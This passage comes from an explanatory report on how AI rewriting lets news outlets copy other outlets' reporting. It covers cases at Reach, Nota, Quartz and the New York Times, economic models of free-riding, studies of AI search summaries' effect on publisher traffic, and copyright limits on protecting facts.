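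Quotations don't show whether the reporting was original either. Among flagged articles with at least one quotation longer than 50 words, 76% included one that Pangram classified as human-written, so AI had not made up everything in those articles. But the mayor's words would look equally human whether the reporter interviewed him or copied them from the Courier.

AI text can also enter an article from outside the newsroom. Russell and colleagues found AI-written quotations in 3.4% of the human-labelled articles they could check, and suggest that the people quoted may have used AI to write their answers. Press releases are another likely route. In *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written*, written for Pangram Labs, Aerts (2026) reports that 48% of the releases on PR Newswire in June 2026 contained AI text, about twice the share a year earlier. If a reporter pastes a paragraph from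 one of these into a story, a detector may flag the story even though the reporter never used AI.

The 18% figure describes material that users at two outlets pasted into a chatbot, not the origins of AI-written articles in American newspapers. Multiplying it by the 9.1% from the other main study therefore would not give the share of American newspaper articles based on AI rewrites of other outlets' work.

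Russell and colleagues recommend that reporters keep notes or logs of how they use AI. If these included the text of each prompt, an editor at the national site could see before publication that a draft on the mayor's resignation had started as the Courier's article.

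## Reported cases of AI copying from other outlets

Journalists have investigated individual cases to find out what detectors and chat logs don't show. They compare a suspect article with the original, then ask the writer or publisher how it was produced. The cases differ in how much the people involved knew about the copying. At Reach and Nota, people chose articles and had an AI tool rewrite them. At Quartz, software collected the sources. A reviewer for the New York Times said he had not noticed that an AI tool had put another critic's words into his draft.

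### Rewriting on purpose

Reach publishes the Mirror, the Express, the Liverpool Echo and many other British titles. Its sites often rewrite each other's articles to get more traffic from the same story, a practice its staff call "ripping". They change the wording because publishers believe that Google ranks exact duplicates lower. *Reach using AI to speed up ‘ripping’* (Maher, 2024) describes Gutenbot, an in-house AI tool for ripping. Reach appears to have begun trials at the Mirror and OK! in November 2023, and at least 20 titles were using the tool by late January 2024.

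A journalist pastes an article into one panel of Gutenbot, and the new version appears in another with the changes highlighted. It swaps in synonyms and rephrases some passages but doesn't rewrite the whole text. The journalist corrects the result and reports any errors by type, such as a quotation the tool left out or made up. Gutenbot also records how the published version differs from its suggestion and uses those differences to adjust later rewrites. One reporter said it could write an article in five minutes. Two journalists said managers had told their teams to produce five such stories a day between them.

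Most of what Gutenbot rewrites already belongs to Reach. Staff also use it on agency copy and some police press releases. Maher reports no case of staff pasting in a competitor's article, although the process would be the same. Rivals therefore lose little, but readers of a local site may get less local news. A reporter at one local title complained that easily churned-out copy was replacing time spent building contacts. A program like the one Cagé and colleagues used would also miss much of the copying because of the synonyms.

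The public learned of this from Reach's staff rather than from readers who had noticed two similar articles. Some early Gutenbot articles ended with a note about AI. Staff said the notes had since disappeared, and Maher could find none in articles from the previous three weeks. Reach said it was extending the tool to more newsrooms after a year of cautious testing, but did not answer questions about quotas or the missing notes. It has since used AI to look for stories as well. *Independent says editors using AI newsroom tools are six times more productive* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a Reach tool that found a local story on page 33 of a 35-page planning document. That use is closer to original reporting because it starts from a document rather than another outlet's article.

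Nota, which sells AI tools to American newsrooms, published rewrites of other companies' articles. In September 2025 it launched 11 local news sites, in English and Spanish, for counties that it said lacked local coverage. The stories were supposed to come from public material, such as press releases and videos of council meetings. Poynter (2026), a nonprofit journalism organisation, found more than 70 stories that used the work of at least 53 local journalists at 29 outlets without attribution.

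Nota's chief executive, Josh Brandau, had described the sites as "nearly automated". Kennedy (2026) likewise writes in *The Boston Globe ends its use of the AI tool Nota* that the tool had been grabbing news content. But Jorge Rodríguez, one of two part-time editors, told Poynter he had chosen the articles himself. He searched Google for the county he was covering and took what came up, including local news stories. He then ran the text through Nota's tools, looked over the result and published it under his own name.

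Rodríguez said he could not have met his quota of 10 to 15 stories a day by ordinary reporting. Brandau told the Wall Street Journal that each story cost less than $10. Rodríguez was earning $30 an hour by the end, so $10 would have paid for 20 minutes of his time. Dulce Ramos, who worked on the sites until December, used only official websites and public images. She listened to recordings of county meetings and averaged 10 to 15 stories a week. This compares only two people, but it suggests that the quota contributed more to the copying than the software did.

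Brandau blamed contractors for not following Nota's editorial standards. Rodríguez, whose name appeared on copied work, said that Nota had no written rules and had never told him to avoid local news stories. The sites' editorial director, who declined to comment, also had a byline on 41 of the stories that Poynter identified.

One of the copied stories was about a bakery in Henrico County, Virginia. Dina Weinstein of the Henrico Citizen had visited the shop, interviewed its staff in Spanish, tasted the cake and taken photographs. Nota's site took nearly all of this material. The rewrites generally kept the original stories' structure and information but dropped references to the outlets that published them. One rewrite accidentally kept the Kansas City Star's statement that "The Star" was not naming four students who faced criminal charges, though it did not mention the newspaper anywhere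 else.

The rewrites also added errors. Some put quotation marks around paraphrases, which Russell and colleagues had also found in American newspapers. In March 2026 one site reported, as if it were new, that Utah's legislature had passed a bill on unlicensed day care. The site had reworked a television station's report from February 2024.

The Citizen's publisher, Tom Lappas, told Axios that Nota had stolen several of his paper's stories and used its photographs without permission. Axios' *AI local news network shuts down after plagiarism found* (2026) reports that Nota took the work down on Friday, 27 March, the day Axios' reporter raised the complaint. The company dismissed Rodríguez on Monday, and all 11 sites were offline by Tuesday. Brandau told Poynter that the sites were experiments never meant for the public, and that each story had perhaps three to nine views. However, Nota had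 listed all 11 addresses in a press release, and one site had a page asking readers for money.

In *Jorge Rodriguez public statement* (2026), the editor apologised to the journalists and said his job had been to explore AI tools, not to do traditional journalism. The Boston Globe, one of Nota's clients, stopped using Nota's tool.

### Software that picks the sources

In January 2025 the business news site Quartz, then owned by G/O Media, began publishing AI-written news compiled from other outlets' reports. The articles appeared under the byline "Quartz Intelligence Newsroom", previously used only for summaries of company earnings. Aftermath's *G/O Media Is Publishing AI Slop Again* (2025) counted 22 articles in one day. According to Gizmodo's *Quartz’s New AI Slop Is Regurgitated AI Slop*, one article, a profile of the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, was compiled from articles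 by the BBC, Forbes, an Italian news site and a site called Devdiscourse.

Quartz linked to sources at the top of every article, but the links led to the pages its AI software had used, which were often not the original reports. Aftermath followed the links in a Quartz article about Reddit communities that had banned posts from Twitter. One led to a Daytona Beach News-Journal story republished by Yahoo, and the other to a New York Post story that took its information from NBC News. Harrison Dupré's *Quartz Is Publishing AI-Generated Articles Based on Other AI Slop* describes similar links to MSN and Yahoo for reporting by the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. The Tow Center later found the same fault when it tested AI search tools.

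Some of the sources seem to have been written by AI. The first of three links in Quartz's article on a legal settlement over insulin prices led to Devdiscourse, which appears to be an automated site. The Devdiscourse page showed no sign of original reporting, and its AI-generated picture misspelled the drug company Novo Nordisk as "NORDIISK". When one LLM summarises another's summary, it can repeat the first one's mistakes and add its own, and the original reporter is less likely to get credit. Within days, Harrison Dupré also reported that Quartz had published a false explanation of why two NASA astronauts were still on the International Space Station.

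G/O's staff drew attention to the articles. Aftermath's writers used to work for G/O, and G/O used to own Gizmodo, so neither outlet was neutral, and both wrote with open contempt. But their claims about the links were easy to check because Quartz had published the links. Every article carried a disclaimer that G/O could not guarantee its accuracy. A few months later, G/O sold Quartz to Redbrick, a Canadian software firm, and all but two of the editorial staff lost their jobs, according to Harrison Dupré's *Quartz Fires All Writers After Move to AI Slop*. This doesn't show that the AI articles caused the sale or the dismissals.

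The website has gone further under Redbrick. *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026) found at least 52 articles by a single writer on 8 October 2026, on subjects from the stock market to dog breeds. That is about one every nine minutes over an eight-hour day, and more than seven times the daily quota on the hard-news desk that Boczkowski observed. Most of the site's articles were rewritten from other sources.

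Press Gazette ran three of the writer's Quartz articles through an AI detector, which labelled two as entirely AI-generated and the third as mostly so (Hobson, 2026, *Quartz after the obituary*). That is a small sample of the thousands Quartz has published by this writer. The pace of publication is better evidence of AI use, because nobody could report and write so much unaided. In 2025 readers could see that AI had written the articles. By October 2026 the articles carried a person's name, and Hobson found few clues on the site about how much of the work AI had done.

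Quartz still appears to publish original journalism in its newsletters and has launched an investigative podcast. Hobson suggests that cheap rewrites might help pay for this work, or might damage the reputation that makes it valuable, but says he doesn't know enough about the business to judge.

Other operators have built whole sites from rewritten articles. In 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, identified 37 sites that used chatbots to rework articles from publishers including the New York Times, Reuters and CNN. Metz reports in *AI chatbots help web content farms copy work from top publishers* that the sites' stories contained text, photos and quotes identical to the originals. Rewording can make copying harder to detect. NewsGuard's *Misinformation Monitor* (2023) found that Grammarly's plagiarism checker had trouble recognising articles that AI had rewritten.

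Prism News, an Israeli start-up, launched in May 2026 and ran more than 200 AI-generated local news and hobby sites. In July, Interlochen Public Radio in Michigan reported that Prism's site for Grand Traverse County republished news from local outlets, slightly altered, under the names of invented journalists. *Prism News shuts down network* (Howard, 2026) reports that Prism produced no original coverage. By mid-August the sites were empty apart from a message that the company had completed its "initial experiment".

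Both Nota and Prism presented their sites as an answer to news deserts, places with little or no local news. Summarising council meetings could help such places, but rewriting local journalism cannot, because it requires local journalists to copy from. Some of the counties Nota covered already had local journalists, and Axios found that several were not on the list of news deserts Nota said it had used.

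### Another critic's words in a draft

The novelist and critic Alex Preston reviewed Jean-Baptiste Andrea's novel *Watching Over Her* for the New York Times on 6 January 2026. Christobel Kent had reviewed it for the Guardian the previous summer. FlowingData's *Writer uses AI in New York Times book review* (2026) quotes some of the overlap. Kent called one character "lazy Machiavellian Stefano", and the Times review used the same words with a comma after "lazy". Kent ended by calling the book a song of love to "a country of contradictions", which became "a love song to a country of contradictions" in the Times.

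Preston told the Guardian that he had used an AI tool on a draft he had already written and had failed to notice the language that it "dropped in". He had also said that the draft was too short and that he was rushing, according to UnHerd, which names the tool as ChatGPT. The tool most likely searched the web for the book, found Kent's review and used it to fill out the text. The LLM could also have learned the review in training, but models seldom reproduce a text almost word for word unless it appeared many times in their training data. The only evidence that Preston did not know is his own account, since the published review would look the same if he had pasted in Kent's article himself.

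A reader noticed the resemblance and told the Times. On 30 March, nearly three months after publication, the paper added an editor's note to the review, according to Kirkus Reviews' *NYT Drops Book Reviewer Who Admits to AI Use*. The Times stopped working with Preston and said it had found no problems in his earlier reviews.

Copying is easier to recognise in a review than in a news report, because two critics are unlikely to describe a character with the same pair of adjectives, whereas two reporters may independently announce a mayor's resignation in the same words. The AI tool had also left much of Kent's wording intact, so a check against other published reviews might have caught the copying before publication. If the tool had paraphrased her opinions, the reader might never have written to the Times.

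### Cleveland.com's rewrite desk

An AI tool can write a newsroom's articles without using anyone else's reporting. In October 2025 Chris Quinn, the editor of Cleveland.com and the Plain Dealer in Ohio, advertised for an "AI rewrite specialist". Advance Local's *AI Rewrite Specialist* describes the job as turning the notes, quotes and other raw material of the paper's own reporters into finished stories. According to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026), the specialist drafts the articles with an in-house version of ChatGPT, then he and the reporters check them, paying particular attention to quotes, which the AI is most likely to get wrong.

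Quinn argues that the desk gives reporters more time to report. In a column quoted in The Lamp's *The Electronic Rewrite Man*, he wrote that taking writing off reporters' hands has freed "an extra workday for them each week". Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the desk, told CJR that reporters filed as many stories as before and spent the extra day in the field. Her example was Hannah Drown, who had time to sit at residents' kitchen tables while covering a plan to turn farmland into an industrial site. Quinn also says the paper has no alternative, writing in an exchange quoted by Poynter that it lacks the resources to do the work without AI.

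Phil Lewis, an editor at HuffPost, wrote that an editor who wants to remove writing from reporters' work should resign. One reason to agree is that reporters often discover what they still need to ask when they try to write the story, and a specialist working from their notes may not notice what is missing. The American Press Institute praised Quinn's openness but said he had not explained how AI made the journalism better. Gina Chua, who studies AI and journalism at the City University of New York, thought AI could plausibly write simple stories, especially if a person checked them.

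The evidence for the extra day comes mainly from the two editors who run the project. But according to Business Report (2026), reporters in three suburban counties have to file four stories a day with the help of AI, and some of these are little more than rewritten press releases. That leaves about two hours for each story, including the reporting. The newsroom's earlier AI tools, which included software that collected material from the web, had also failed to free up reporters' time, because they turned up so many stories that reporters spent more time typing than ever. Comparing how many people reporters interviewed before and after the desk opened would test Quinn's claim better than counting stories.

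The desk's bylines have also caused trouble. AI-drafted stories normally carry only the reporter's name, and Quinn compares AI to Excel, whose use newspapers don't disclose either. If the reporter did little more than forward a press release, the byline also names the "Advance Local Express Desk". In September 2026 the reporter Kaitlin Durbin accused Cleveland.com of putting her name on an Express Desk article without her knowledge or consent, according to a Futurism report quoted in Dynamics of Writing's *The Cleveland Plain Dealer’s AI department co-opted a staffer’s byline* (2026). Unlike Nota's false credits, this one gave a reporter responsibility for work that she says was not hers.

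None of these critics accuses the desk of copying rivals. It uses the same kind of software as Reach and Nota, but the facts come from the paper's own reporters. This prevents copying only if staff enter their own reporting into the tool. A reporter who had three stories and needed a fourth could paste in another outlet's article, as Rodríguez did.

### Copying that nobody recognises

*AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) is Press Gazette's running list of the main cases in which AI use in journalism has gone wrong. Of its 25 entries in July 2026, about 18 concerned invented people, quotes, books, facts or pictures. Only one, the New York Times review, concerned copying from another outlet. The rest included breaches of newsroom AI rules and chatbot replies left in published text.

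The list leaves out known copying at Nota and Quartz. It records the technology site CNET, which corrected 41 of 77 AI-written stories in 2023, as a case of factual errors, but Plagiarism Today's *CNET's AI Plagiarism Debacle* says the stories also contained plagiarism. Counting all three would raise the number of copying cases to four, still far below the number of fabrications.

Some AI fabrications also began with another outlet's work. Peter Vandermeersch, a former chief executive of Mediahuis Ireland, used AI tools to summarise reports for his blog, including an interview with the editor of the New York Times, and published quotes that the tools had made up. A journalist at the Dutch newspaper NRC found quotes he could not verify in 15 of 53 posts. If the summaries had been accurate, perhaps nobody would have looked into how he was using other people's reporting.

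Copied stories are harder to catch than invented material. People can recognize quotes they never gave, and a reader who tries to buy an invented book soon finds that it doesn't exist. A copied story may contain only true facts and real people, so someone has to know both versions to notice the copying. Even the original reporter may not know about the copy. Daniel Woodruff, whose day care report Nota's site reused, had heard of Nota's Utah sites but didn't know they had copied two of his stories until Poynter contacted him. Community Journals, a South Carolina publisher, was paying Nota $99 a month for its tools and didn't know that Nota had copied two of its articles.

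Copying could be more common than invention even though Press Gazette's list records fewer cases of it. If the list includes one in ten inventions but only one in 200 cases of copying, 18 recorded inventions would imply 180 real ones, and a single recorded case of copying would imply 200. Nobody knows the true detection rates, so the list cannot show which problem is more common.

Whether an outlet discloses its sources also affects which cases come to light. Quartz's AI news articles each listed their sources, which helped Aftermath report on them within about two days of publication. Nota's rewrites usually left out the original outlet, and the copying went on for about five months before Axios asked about it. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but outlets that hide their sources will probably be harder to catch. However, the known cases can also make AI's share of copying look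 larger than it is, because AI mishaps are news in themselves, while Press Gazette would rarely cover a rewrite done by hand.

The cases prove that each of these routes from one outlet's article to another's exists, and they show some of the ways attribution gets lost. To find out how often such copying happens, researchers would have to trace the sources of the facts in a random sample of published articles, including articles no one had complained about.

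## Economic models and audience data on the reward for original reporting

Nota spent less than $10 on each story, according to its chief executive, while the Henrico Citizen had to send a reporter to the bakery. Earning money from reporting that someone else paid for is free-riding. News is easy to free-ride on because nearly all of its cost comes before publication. The Courier's story takes three weeks of work with the council's records whether a hundred people read it or a million. Once it is published, anyone can reuse the facts for almost nothing, and copyright generally protects wording, not facts. If too much of the income goes to outlets that copy, fewer outlets will pay for reporting.

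### Loyalty against a taste for original work

Copying does less damage if readers prefer the original. Alongside their French data, Cagé and colleagues present a simple model of how readers choose between the two. One outlet publishes an original story and another copies it. The copying outlet's usual readers get some satisfaction from staying there, perhaps because they like its politics or tone. The model represents this loyalty as *u*, and how much each reader values original work as *v*.

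Reading the original is worth *v* to that reader. The copy is worth *u* plus a fraction λ of *v*, where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how good the copy is. The reader therefore switches to the original if *v* is greater than *u* ÷ (1 − λ). If *v* is spread evenly across readers between zero and twice its average, *v̄*, the share who switch is 1 − *u* ÷ (2(1 − λ)*v̄*), or zero if that is negative.

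Suppose loyalty is worth 1 and tastes run from 0 to 8. If the copy is half as good as the original, everyone with a taste above 2 switches to the original, which is 75% of readers. If it is three-quarters as good, the cut-off rises to 4 and 50% switch. At seven-eighths, the cut-off is 8 and nobody switches. A small improvement to a copy that is already good can therefore take more readers from the original outlet than a large improvement to a poor one.

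In 2013, French readers moved between outlets enough for this choice to matter. Those who read news online used 2.35 outlets on average, and even the audience of the most isolated outlet, the broadcaster TF1, typically used two others. Copies also tended to lack the original's photographs and graphics. In principle, a copy can help the original outlet by introducing it to new readers, as pirated songs sometimes do for musicians, but only if it names its source, and few copies did.

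The model also predicts that originality brings a smaller reward where copying is heavier. In the French data, a 50-point rise in an article's originality rate went with 40.5% more estimated readers at heavily copied outlets and 49% more at other outlets. This difference fits the model, but heavily copied outlets also differ from the rest in other ways.

### When a story pays for itself

The same reasoning gives a break-even rule. Let *C* be the cost of reporting a story, *R* the total revenue from the original and all its copies, and *s* the original outlet's share of that revenue. The outlet covers its cost if *s* × *R* is at least *C*, which means *s* must be at least *C* ÷ *R*.

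Suppose a French newspaper spends €3,000 on an investigation and all versions of the story together earn €6,000. To cover its costs, the newspaper must keep at least half of that revenue. The table applies three shares from the French study, on the assumption that the newspaper's share of revenue equals original text's share of output or reading.

| Share kept | What the share measures in the French data | Newspaper's revenue | Profit or loss |
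|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | Original text as a share of everything published | €1,980 | −€1,020 |
| 45.4% | Its share of reading, if a site's articles all had equal views | €2,724 | −€276 |
| 61.4% | Its share of reading, if views followed Facebook shares | €3,684 | +€684 |

Only the last share covers the cost. The first would apply if readers picked articles at random, without caring which were original.

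These shares are averages over all kinds of news, so they are a rough guide to any one story. They may be too low for a newspaper's own investigation because they count agency copy, which outlets pay for, as unoriginal. Excluding agency text, the lowest estimate of the share of reading that went to original text was 79.7%, which would bring in €4,782. But the French method missed rewritten articles altogether, which makes all the shares too high.

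Reporting can still pay at a smaller share, but each story must bring in more revenue. At 61.4%, a €3,000 investigation covers its cost if all versions together earn at least €4,886. At 45.4% they must earn €6,608, and at 33% they must earn €9,091. Expensive stories that interest few people would be dropped first, including much local investigative work.

In practice, €3,000 is a lot for an article to earn from advertising. Cagé and colleagues cite a Deloitte estimate, based on data from 2011 to 2013, that a visit to a European newspaper's website was worth between €0.04 and €0.08. At those values, earning €3,000 would take between 37,500 and 75,000 visits. Le Monde's articles averaged fewer than 20,000 visitors each in 2017.

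Some owners will pay for reporting that loses money. Public broadcasters have a duty to inform, and some private owners want political influence. In the French data, 39.5% of public media's text was original, compared with 31.6% for private media. An investigation may also win subscribers or build a reputation over several years, and a single story's advertising revenue doesn't include those benefits.

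### What AI changes in the calculation

AI reduces the cost of copying, but falling LLM prices explain only part of the saving. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold to 1,000-fold, depending on the task and the level of performance. At Epoch AI's rate, rewriting an article with an LLM for one cent would cost less than a tenth of a cent a year later, a difference too small to matter to a publisher. Most of the saving comes from not paying a writer for twenty minutes of work, which would cost $10 at the rate Nota paid its editor. Further price drops mainly make it affordable to monitor every rival all day.

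Quick copying can discourage reporting even when the reporting makes a profit, because the reporter's time might earn more if spent on rewrites. In the best case above, the French newspaper earns €3,684 from 15 working days. If the same reporter wrote ten rewrites a day by hand, each would have to earn €24.56 to match that. At the pace of the Quartz writer with at least 52 articles in a day, each would need to earn only €4.72. By Deloitte's estimate, about 60 to 120 visits would bring in that much.

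That calculation assumes that 780 extra rewrites would find readers. Nota's rewrites got only a handful of views each, so they would have fallen far short. Publishers that already have a large audience or rank well in search results pose a greater threat.

Speed matters because an outlet keeps all the revenue until the first copy appears. Suppose the French newspaper keeps 45% of whatever the story earns after that. To reach the 50% it needs, it must earn about 9% of the total revenue before anyone copies it. An LLM that rewrites the story within minutes could eliminate that head start, although French outlets often followed each other within minutes in 2013 too.

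An LLM can also make the copy a closer substitute for the original, raising λ. A person in a hurry might copy two paragraphs of a long investigation, but could use an LLM to condense all of it with no more effort. LLM rewrites drop names and add errors, which should lower their value, but only for readers who notice. Journalists dropped fewer names in the Danish comparison, so a careful human rewrite may still be the closer substitute.

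Finally, readers can switch to the original only if they know which outlet has it, as they do in the model. If half of those who would prefer the original cannot tell which it is, the share who switch in the earlier example falls from 75% to 37.5%. AI search tools that cite the copy would reduce switching in this way even if the copy were poor.

### Cheaper reporting and scarcer exclusives

AI can also reduce the cost of original reporting. If it saved reporters one day in five, as the editor of Cleveland.com says it does there, the €3,000 investigation would cost €2,400. The newspaper would then need 40% of the revenue to break even, so it would make a profit with a share of 45.4% but still lose money with 33%. The saving depends on the story, since AI can read a council's accounts in minutes but can't speed up getting a reluctant clerk to talk. Rivals can also use the same tools to match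 the story from public documents, which would reduce the original outlet's share.

A second argument for optimism is that readers may value exclusive work more once copies are widespread. In the earlier example, if the copy is three-quarters as good and the average taste for originality rises from 4 to 5, the share of readers who switch rises from 50% to 60%. This change in taste seems most likely to help outlets that sell subscriptions. Mediapart, which was known for breaking scandals, was the exception among French news sites in 2013 in having a well-developed subscription business.

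An exclusive story stops being exclusive when a rival rewrites it, which weakens the argument. Subscribers pay for access to the audit and the interviews, but someone who only wants to know why the mayor resigned can read the free copy. Scarcity protects reporting whose value lies in detail, such as a database or a long interview, better than it protects a scoop that fits in one sentence.

### The supply of truthful news

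The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Sanford Grossman argued in 1980 that if market prices already reflected all available information, nobody would have a reason to pay to collect it, and the information that made the prices accurate would disappear. Stiglitz told Fortune (2026) that his recent work with Màxim Ventura-Bolet extends this idea to AI companies that take publishers' material without paying.

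*The Impact of AI and Digital Platforms on the Information Ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) models news producers that earn money from visits, through advertising and data collection. Producers can publish truthful or untruthful content, and consumers differ in how well they can tell the two apart. AI and digital platforms have four main effects in the model: they process and transmit information more efficiently, reduce visits to producers, change the cost of producing misinformation, and change how well consumers can judge quality.

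Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet find that without adequate regulation, including protection of intellectual property, the amount of truthful information may fall while the share of misinformation rises. Their finding goes further than the break-even rule, which implies only that some investigations will not happen. If false stories cost much less to produce than truthful ones, a loss of visits can make the truthful ones unprofitable first.

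*Discussion of "The impact of AI and digital platforms"* (Li, 2025) describes the central trade-off as gains in gathering and transmitting information against losses in producing it. Measurement is needed to determine how the two balance. The theory concerns AI companies and platforms, not newsrooms that copy each other. A newspaper loses the same revenue from a lost visit whether the reader stays with a chatbot or a rival newspaper, but the rival may spend some of the money on its own reporting.

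### Measured clicks after AI summaries

Google's AI Overviews provide the best available evidence on how often people read a restatement instead of the original, because researchers can hide them from some users but not others.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, used a browser extension to control whether people saw AI Overviews. They recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 and followed them for up to two weeks. One group saw Google as usual. For a second group, the extension removed any AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of people in these two groups noticed no change or were unsure whether there had been one.

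An AI Overview came up for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people made an average of 0.38 clicks to outside websites when they saw the overview and 0.61 when the extension hid it, so the overviews cut clicks by 38%. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups behaved alike, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. People also searched equally often in both groups, so extra searches did not make up for the lost clicks. Across all searches, clicks fell by about 16%.

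Google argues that AI Overviews help people find useful pages and send publishers better visits. In a later account of the experiment, Agarwal and Sen report that people who clicked through to publishers' pages stayed no longer when overviews were present. Links inside the overviews supplied only about 8% of clicks. They also put the fall in clicks slightly higher, at 39.8%, and found that clicks fell only when the overview was at the very top of the page.

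The experiment covered desktop computers and websites of every kind, so the loss for news could be larger or smaller. A reader checking whether the mayor of Harwick has resigned may need only the overview, but one who wants to read the audit will probably click.

Pew Research Center's data from a more representative group of Americans show a similar pattern. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the browsing of 900 adults in March 2025. People clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on only 1% of visits to pages that had one. The study was observational, and the gap may partly reflect that questions that trigger an overview are easier to answer without a click. The difference remained after the researchers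 accounted for each query's length and form. They collected the results pages in April, so some people may have seen a different page in March.

A third study, *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026), measured visits to the publisher's site. Because Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024 but not in the European Union until 2025, the study compared search visits to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and, separately, in French. English articles lost 5.45% of their search visits relative to the German versions and 4.82% relative to the French. Americans supply only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic, so if the whole loss came from them, they made roughly 12% to 14% fewer visits from search.

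Earlier services that collected headlines had the opposite effect. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite studies in which Spanish publishers lost traffic when Google News became unavailable in Spain, and American publishers lost traffic when Google News removed Associated Press articles. Readers who see a headline with a link still have a reason to click, which a full answer often removes. This evidence suggests that the morning newsletter's single sentence about the Courier's story could bring the paper readers, while a complete rewrite is more likely to take them away.

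### What publishers report

Publishers' own figures are more recent and often worse, but they measure total traffic, which many things affect. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a Digital Content Next survey of publishers in which visits from Google fell by a median of 10% year on year over eight weeks in mid-2025. Twice as many publishers reported falls as gains.

Some large companies have lost much more. Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and PCMag, told investors that visits from Google's unpaid search results fell about 37% in the third quarter of 2026, after a 23% fall a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic*). Together, these falls cut such visits by about half in two years. The company's material appeared in Google's AI answers about 2.7 billion times, nearly ten times the number of clicks it received from Google Search. Many of the people who saw those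 answers would never have visited its sites, so each appearance can't be counted as a lost click.

At USA TODAY Co., advertising revenue that depends on visitors from search fell 32% in the same quarter. The company blamed fewer search visits, the loss of an advertising partner, and a new Google rule against pages that interfere with the browser's back button. Its monthly visitors fell 14%, from 187 million to 161 million. The totals are probably more reliable than the explanations, because investors can sue a company that misleads them. Both companies also have a stake in blaming AI or Google, since Ziff Davis is suing OpenAI and USA TODAY Co. is suing Google.

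Comparing traffic over long periods can lead people to blame AI for losses that began before it. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, but AI Overviews reached all American users only in May 2024, two-thirds of the way through that period.

### Licensing income

Some publishers recover part of the loss by licensing their work to AI companies. People Inc., which owns People magazine, Allrecipes and Investopedia, earned $52.7 million from licensing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo's *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions* (2026). That was 49% more than a year earlier and about 18% of its digital revenue. The total includes payments from Apple News and other partners, so the share from AI companies is unknown.

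The extra licensing income, about $17 million, helped People Inc.'s digital revenue grow 2% even though visits to its main websites fell 26% and digital advertising fell 8%. The company had already become less dependent on search, with Google's share of its traffic falling from 54% to 24% by late 2025, according to Digiday's *Publishers swap traffic angst for strategy in Q3 earnings*. It is still cutting 195 jobs. Because it publishes recipes and celebrity news, its results are a poor guide to how licensing would affect a local paper.

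New deals continue to appear. *ChatGPT reaches a fifth of Google search volume as Taboola blames AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic signed its first news licence in November 2026. But Agarwal and Sen share IPPR's concern that small publishers will miss out. They add that a payment cannot replace what a publisher gains from visits, such as new subscribers and knowledge of its readers.

Whether licensing encourages reporting also depends on how the buyer pays. In the worked example, a payment of €276 for the story would cover the newspaper's loss at a 45.4% share. A fixed annual fee for the whole archive would help keep the newsroom open, but the newspaper would receive that fee whether or not it did the investigation. A licence with an AI company also does not oblige a rival newsroom to pay for rewriting the story.

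### Paradium.AI's losses

Cheap AI content does not guarantee a profit either. The Arena Group, the publisher of Parade, TheStreet and Men's Journal, renamed itself Paradium.AI in August 2026 and bought a company whose software turns data into stories. It lost $3.6 million in the third quarter, compared with a profit of $6.9 million in the same quarter of 2025 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *The Company That Published Fake Journalists in Sports Illustrated is Collapsing Dramatically*). The company blamed lower traffic from other sites, including Google Discover, which recommends articles to phone users.

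Paradium.AI's revenue was already falling before the company took that name. It fell 36% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Quartr's *Paradium.AI (PAAI) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026), and 50.7% in the second, according to Quartr's list of later results. The first-quarter summary also mentions lower advertising prices, more than $1 million in severance and professional fees, the cost of integrating an online shopping business, and technical tests on the websites. Quartr's *Paradium.AI (PAAI) Q4 2025 earnings summary* also mentions changes to search algorithms.

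The company was already using AI heavily in the first quarter, so its AI strategy could have contributed to the losses, but the accounts don't separate its effect from other causes. They also don't show that the company copied other outlets. The case still illustrates a limit on free-riding, since a publisher that relies on Google for readers can lose them even if its articles cost little to produce.

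### Losses to rival newsrooms

None of these studies isolates the effect of AI rewriting by rival newsrooms. The search experiments measure what happens when Google restates a page, and company accounts don't separate the effect of lost search visits from other changes in the business. A rival's rewrite may take fewer readers than an AI Overview because it does not sit above the original on the results page, or more if the rival's loyal readers would otherwise have looked for the story elsewhere.

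The French study comes closest, though it predates LLMs. An article received 3.9% fewer Facebook shares when other outlets had copied 50 percentage points more of it, after adjusting for its originality, length and other characteristics. Cagé and colleagues caution that this result is hard to interpret because rivals tend to copy the best articles, which would have attracted more readers anyway. The true loss could therefore be larger.

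An experiment could avoid that problem by choosing at random which stories to rewrite. Reach is well placed to run one, because its titles use AI to rewrite each other's articles and it can count the readers of both versions. For example, comparing the readership of Liverpool Echo stories that the Mirror rewrote with those it didn't would show how much of the original's audience a rewrite takes.

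## Court rulings and newsroom rules on rewriting

A newspaper that loses readers to a rival's rewrite often has no legal claim, because copyright protects the wording of a story, not the facts in it. Newsroom codes set stricter standards than the law, chiefly that journalists should credit the outlet that found the facts.

### What copyright leaves free

The £340,000 payment and the name of the paving firm's owner are facts, so any outlet may report them, even though the Courier spent three weeks establishing them. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a dispute over a copied phone directory, the US Supreme Court ruled that the work of collecting facts does not make them copyrightable. An author can own a selection or arrangement of facts if it shows some originality. The Courier therefore owns its sentences and perhaps its selection and arrangement of the facts. The national site may publish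 every fact the story revealed, in its own words and order.

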